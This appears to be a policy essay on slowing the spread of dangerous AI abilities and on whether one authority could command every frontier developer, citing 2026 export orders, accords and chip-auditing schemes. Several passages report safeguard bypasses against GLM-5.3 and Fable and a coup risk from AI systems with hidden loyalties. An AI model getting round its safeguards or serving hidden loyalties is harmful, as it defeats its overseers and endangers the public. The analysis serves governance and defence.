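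Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of weights and by forecasting dangerous abilities before a model has them. If tests give six months' warning, a four-month lag gives them ten months to prepare. Toner's examples of how to use the time include helping power and water companies improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

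Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the largest trial of this idea so far. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. The researchers got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude.

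Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in making a rival look dangerous and their own programme look useful. But CAISI independently found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The benefit to defenders is harder to check, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Ten thousand flaws in five months is more than 65 a day, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

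### Is 4 to 12 months long enough?

The makers of some software, such as browsers, can repair a flaw and send the update to most users within weeks. But the update also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 has used Firefox fixes to build working attacks before users received the fixes. Organisations that install updates slowly therefore become more exposed when a fix comes out, and a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install it at all.

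Attackers can do damage with models that are behind the frontier. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. In April, DeepSeek's best model had been about eight months behind the frontier. The breaches suggest that some well-funded institutions had not made good use of that time to prepare, though the reports don't show whether faster updates would have stopped the attacker.

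Much of the necessary preparation is ordinary security work. Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI-run attacks so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that current models generate a lot of conspicuous network activity and are fairly easy to detect. Organisations can fix their passwords and monitor their networks now, without access to frontier AI.

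Biosecurity defenses take longer to prepare. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, in an emergency with almost unlimited funding. A vaccine against many viruses would take years. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as close to that ability. If open-weight models followed four to eight months later, the buffer was over by about the end of that year. An attacker still needs materials and laboratory skills, so screening DNA orders can help even after the models have spread.

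Institutions are even slower. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would replace the diffusion rule, and took 18 months to do so. That is longer than most current estimates of the lag, even though the agency was changing its own rules without a vote in Congress. New laws and new regulators usually take longer, so governments have to start on them before the first dangerous model appears.

The buffer is longer against attackers with little money. Toner estimates that an ability that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A criminal group that can rent a server gets the same ability much sooner. She also acknowledges that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive at once. That combination becomes more likely if AI-driven research speeds up the frontier, as it has begun to do at Anthropic.

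### Is wide diffusion itself a protection?

Supporters of open weights object to delaying the spread of models. If only a few companies have the best models, those companies and their governments can raise prices, choose who gets access and cut off the rest, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. This is harder when there are several independent suppliers. Open weights also help defenders, especially those too small to be invited into a programme like Glasswing.

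Open weights also let outsiders check developers' claims and repeat each other's tests, though they don't reveal the training data or methods. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and found it further behind the frontier than DeepSeek's results suggested. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's permission to study the company's progress, and much of its evidence stayed secret.

The main reply is that attack may spread faster than defence. An attacker needs to download a model only once and find one weak organisation, while defenders have to protect all of them. The congressional report puts the cost of removing a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of compute. A company that waits six months can still publish its model, but it can't take the model back if it publishes too early. Open weights also protect against monopoly less than they seem to, because five American companies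 own most of the chips needed to run the models for millions of users.

Both sides are partly right because they worry about different abilities. Most of the case against monopoly concerns work like accounting or translation, and an open model that is good at these would harm few people. The case for delay concerns a few abilities, such as building cyberattacks or helping to make pathogens. A developer could test for these and hold back only the models that have them until defenders have had time to act. Older open-weight models would remain available for research and as a backup. This would keep most of the benefits of openness, but the newest models would stay in fewer hands for longer.

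Such a delay works only if every developer near the frontier follows it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but neither Anthropic nor the American government had any power over Z.ai.

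## Could one authority command every frontier developer?

A delay that binds Anthropic but not Z.ai ends when Z.ai catches up. The obvious remedy is a single authority that both companies have to obey. Such an authority would need four things:

1. It knows who is able to build a frontier model, including those who would rather stay hidden.
2. Its orders bind each of them.
3. It finds out about disobedience before the builder has finished.
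4. It can then stop the builder, or make carrying on too costly.

One authority could command every frontier developer most easily if they were all in the same country, because a government can use its laws, courts and police on its own companies. In an alliance, each member keeps its own legal system, so the leading state has to persuade the other governments before it can control their companies. No authority has that kind of power over all states. The UN Security Council comes closest, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto its decisions.

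In November 2026 the American government alone could give orders to the three leading developers and to Meta and SpaceXAI. An authority that included its allies would cover few additional developers, the best known being Mistral, but it would also cover the makers of lithography machines, processors and memory. It would cover the Chinese developers only if the Chinese government agreed.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

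The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market is the best evidence of how a state commands its own companies. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barring foreigners from access arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same day.

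The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, the letter relied on two powers: one covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second against every foreigner. The department had also never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

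Anthropic obeyed within hours, even though the order's legal basis was doubtful. The government had other ways to put pressure on the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares, which would have been difficult while the government could switch off its models at will. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

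On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the method that prompted the order in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

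The order applied to only one company. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it. The order covered none of these models, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, came from Moonshot in China, where an American order has no force. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order did not keep this ability from an attacker willing to use a different model.

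The US government asked OpenAI to limit its release but did not order it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced on 26 June that the new models would go to a small group of partners first because of this request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at about 20 approved organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that officials approved customers one at a time, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against going ahead without more agencies' consent. The wider release followed in July.

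An executive order of 2 June had made such reviews voluntary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that the order let developers offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners got it. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, because its rival had lost a product two weeks earlier.

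Both cases concerned who could use a finished model. Compliance was easy to check because anyone could try to log in. The government did not order either company to stop training, which would have been much harder to check from outside.

### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

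- technical limits and monitoring while it trains and runs its models, including checks that they don't break into other systems
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards.

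Of the four requirements, the accord helps most with detection, because an auditor inside a company can see things that outsiders can't. But a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law. All six signatories are American, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Even if all six kept every promise, the accord would not restrict the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

### How the number of builders matters

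If each of n actors complies with probability p, and each decides independently, the chance that all of them comply is

p^n

| Actors | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

These figures are for a single decision. If each actor instead has a 0.95 chance of complying in each year, the chance that all three keep a five-year pause is 46 per cent.

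Developers' decisions are correlated because they face the same events. Suppose that relations are calm 90 per cent of the time, when each of 20 developers complies with probability 0.99. In a crisis, the other 10 per cent, each complies with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but all 20 comply 74 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if they decided independently. In a crisis, however, about eight of the 20 refuse at once, probably when obedience matters most.

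Large groups are also harder to keep in an agreement because a developer may agree to stop only if it thinks the others will stop too. If there are three developers and each has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that a given developer's two counterparts both comply is 90 per cent. With 20 developers, the chance that the other 19 all comply is only 38 per cent. A developer that wants at least even odds will then refuse, and the others, who can predict this, have even less reason to comply.

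When an authority uses its power over developers, it can lead others to start building models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that saw Washington cut off access in June now have a strong reason to build their own models or find other suppliers.

The number of governments can matter more than the number of companies. If every company obeyed its government, a pause would hold as long as the American and Chinese governments both kept to it. If each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the pause would have a 64 per cent chance of holding, whether China had three developers or 30.

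### Governing suppliers instead of builders

A shared chip supply changes the arithmetic, because an authority can then punish any refuser through the same few companies. Suppose that cutting off chips works nine times out of ten, and that when it works it stops everyone who refuses. Among 20 actors at 0.95, the order now holds with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.94

The authority needs perhaps half a dozen suppliers to comply, and even one may be enough. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each controlled nuclear good that can also have civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

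But cutting off chips to a developer that refuses to comply takes years to work, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. If Chinese companies got no more chips while everyone else's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, their share of the world's AI compute would fall from about 5 per cent to about half a per cent in two years. They would no longer be able to reach the frontier, but they could still train another model like Kimi K2.5. China also makes some chips of its own.

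An authority that controls the chip supply therefore has much more power over who leads than over who follows a few months behind. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their purpose if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge clusters unnecessary. Better algorithms have already made such clusters unnecessary for matching last year's models.

### Five arrangements

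The proposals for central control differ mainly in whom they could command and what they would do to someone who refused.

| Arrangement | Finding builders | Binding orders | Detecting disobedience | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | Easy at home | American companies only | Easy inside the project | American law at home, none abroad |
| Allied partnership | Through members' chip sales | Members, by agreement | Shared sites and audits | Loss of chips |
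| Inspection agency with a chip treaty | Register of chips | Member states, through their own laws | Inspections | Loss of imported chips |
| Agreement between the US and China | Nearly all builders are in the two countries | Both, while both want it | Each inspects the other | Ending the agreement; pressure on third countries |
| Threat of sabotage | Spying | None | Spying | Cyberattacks or military strikes |

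Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to bring the leading laboratories' researchers into one secure project by 2027 or 2028, with the companies working for it much as defence contractors do. The events of June 2026 suggest that the companies would obey. He proposed to deal with all other developers by staying ahead of them. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave time to slow down for safety, but that one or two months would not. The current lead of four to eight months falls between the two, and an American crash programme would give the Chinese government a reason to shorten it.

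Belfield proposes a public-private partnership that includes both the United States and its allies. They would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it works, and gradually absorb the remaining private projects. All the largest training runs would then take place at a few guarded sites. The allies would join because membership would give them chips and a share in the model.

They would need to trust Washington to keep that bargain. Anthropic had extended Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the American government cut them all off. Allied cooperation so far is much looser. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a statement on AI supply chains, affirms a shared commitment to prosperity and economic security, which is much weaker than agreeing to follow another country's orders.

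The inspection agency Belfield proposes would leave the models with companies and check that each state regulates them properly. States would make developers report large training runs in advance, and could later make them wait for approval. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would allow exports of advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified. Every chip would get an identity number, and auditors would track it from owner to owner.

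To find secret training runs, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported run answers too late. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If a cheat uses 1 per cent of a country's chips, checking 300 at random finds at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. A run like Kimi K2.5's would use only about 0.2 per cent of a million chips, so the auditor would need almost 1,600 checks for the same chance of finding one. The auditor could not send puzzles to smuggled chips that nobody has registered.

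The agency's penalty is also weakest against China and the United States, the countries that matter most. A state without its own chip industry would lose a lot by leaving the agreement, but China, which has one, would lose less. Penalizing the United States would require Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cut off an ally that helps defend them.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover almost every developer within a year of the frontier. Other countries would find it hard to stay out, because they have few chips and depend on suppliers that the two governments can influence. Leicht's coalition of middle powers could not buy its 3 million chips if the United States objected. But the two governments would remain separate authorities, and they would give developers the same orders only as long as both wanted to.

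So far the U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. In September they set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match apart from the name they use for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

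Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Bessent said the understanding on military use would not change the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A real limit would require the United States to give up its lead and both sides to expose their secrets to inspectors. In Gan's illustrative model, it would last one to three years at best.

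Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence as a substitute for agreement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

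Deterrence doesn't require trust, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the fear of being attacked by mistake will persuade states to accept inspections. But deterrence can only stop projects, and it works badly when outsiders can't see how far a project has got. METR needed 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company had sped up. A spy with less access could miss a dangerous advance or report one that never happened. Backup copies of a model would also survive an attack on the site that trained it. The danger of a mistake grows quickly with the number of states, because three rivals form three pairs that have to watch each other, while 20 form 190.

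### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on scarce inputs made in large, visible plants. The nuclear record shows that imperfect control can be worth having. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do.

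Nuclear governance offers no precedent for a single chain of command. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority whose punishments no state could veto, but the Soviet Union refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded eleven years later, inspects and reports but cannot command states. It refers violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

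The comparison fails because nuclear material is unlike AI chips and models. The agency's inspectors count 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Unlike these thresholds, the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks at least threefold every year. AI models can also be copied by sending a file, which bombs can't. Few businesses have any use for plutonium, but companies around the world buy AI chips for ordinary work, so inspectors would have to find a forbidden use among millions of permitted ones.

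### The dispute over concentrated power

The main argument for central command is that it could enforce a pause. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, but it would lose much less if every developer paused together. Developers also would not have to skip safety tests for fear that a competitor would release first. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, the power to stop everyone could justify large sacrifices. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a clear and fair law.

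One reply is that a national project stops the race between companies but may speed up the race between countries, which is harder to end. A more serious objection is that it could give whoever runs it too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that replace them might obey one person, or have hidden loyalties built in by their developers. If one project has the only advanced models, whoever runs it may face no effective resistance.

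The June 2026 order gives some support to this worry. Months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder considers that dispute a likely factor in the order, though nobody has shown that it was. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who wants government to be able to block models in extraordinary cases. He argued that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism", and that this one lacked it.

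Supporters of central command can answer that these dangers come mostly from the power to build and use AI, so an authority could have only the power to stop others from doing so. That would remove much of the risk of a coup but not the risk of favouritism, because an official who stops some companies and spares others decides who wins. Published reasons, equal rules and quick appeals to a court would help. The June letter provided neither published reasons nor equal rules.

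Another answer is to require two independent bodies to approve any potentially dangerous system before it is deployed. If each would wrongly approve one dangerous system in ten, both would approve only one in a hundred. But if each would also wrongly reject one safe system in ten, 19 per cent of safe systems would be rejected. These figures assume that the bodies are independent, which they are not if they report to the same president.

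A central authority is also a single point of failure. If several laboratories work separately, the others may notice when one misjudges a danger, but a mistake at the only project affects everything. One site is easier to guard than five, but a thief who breaks in gets the best model there is. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, let alone a hostile state.

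On balance, there is a stronger case for a power to stop dangerous releases, limited by law and open to challenge in court, than for putting all development under one command. Such a power would restrict freedom less and could still produce a pause at home. Neither it nor a national project would do anything about developers abroad.

### Why orders come too late for released weights

A single order switched off Fable for all its users in an evening, but an authority cannot recall weights that are already public. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded them, and each would independently delete them on request with probability 0.999. The chance that every copy is deleted is 37 per cent, and with 10,000 people it is practically zero. The authority would also have to identify everyone who had downloaded the weights.

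A government can still order cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would make it slower and more expensive to use at scale. It can also forbid the publisher from releasing the next version. But an order can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation altogether only if it comes before the release and reaches every developer close to having that ability.

### What works without command

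Many useful kinds of cooperation still work when one party refuses. If 20 developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of obeying an order to stop, all 20 will obey only 36 per cent of the time, but on average 19 will. For sharing warnings about a new kind of attack, 19 developers are almost as good as 20.

The scheme Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others is of this kind. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one such method was serious and had no common scale to settle it. Early testing by governments works the same way, since each model they see in advance gives defenders some warning even if other developers refuse.

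The incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs only two parties, and both have an interest in using it. If an AI agent from one country accidentally breaks into the other's power grid, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel doesn't require either government to trust the other with its models or accept its orders.
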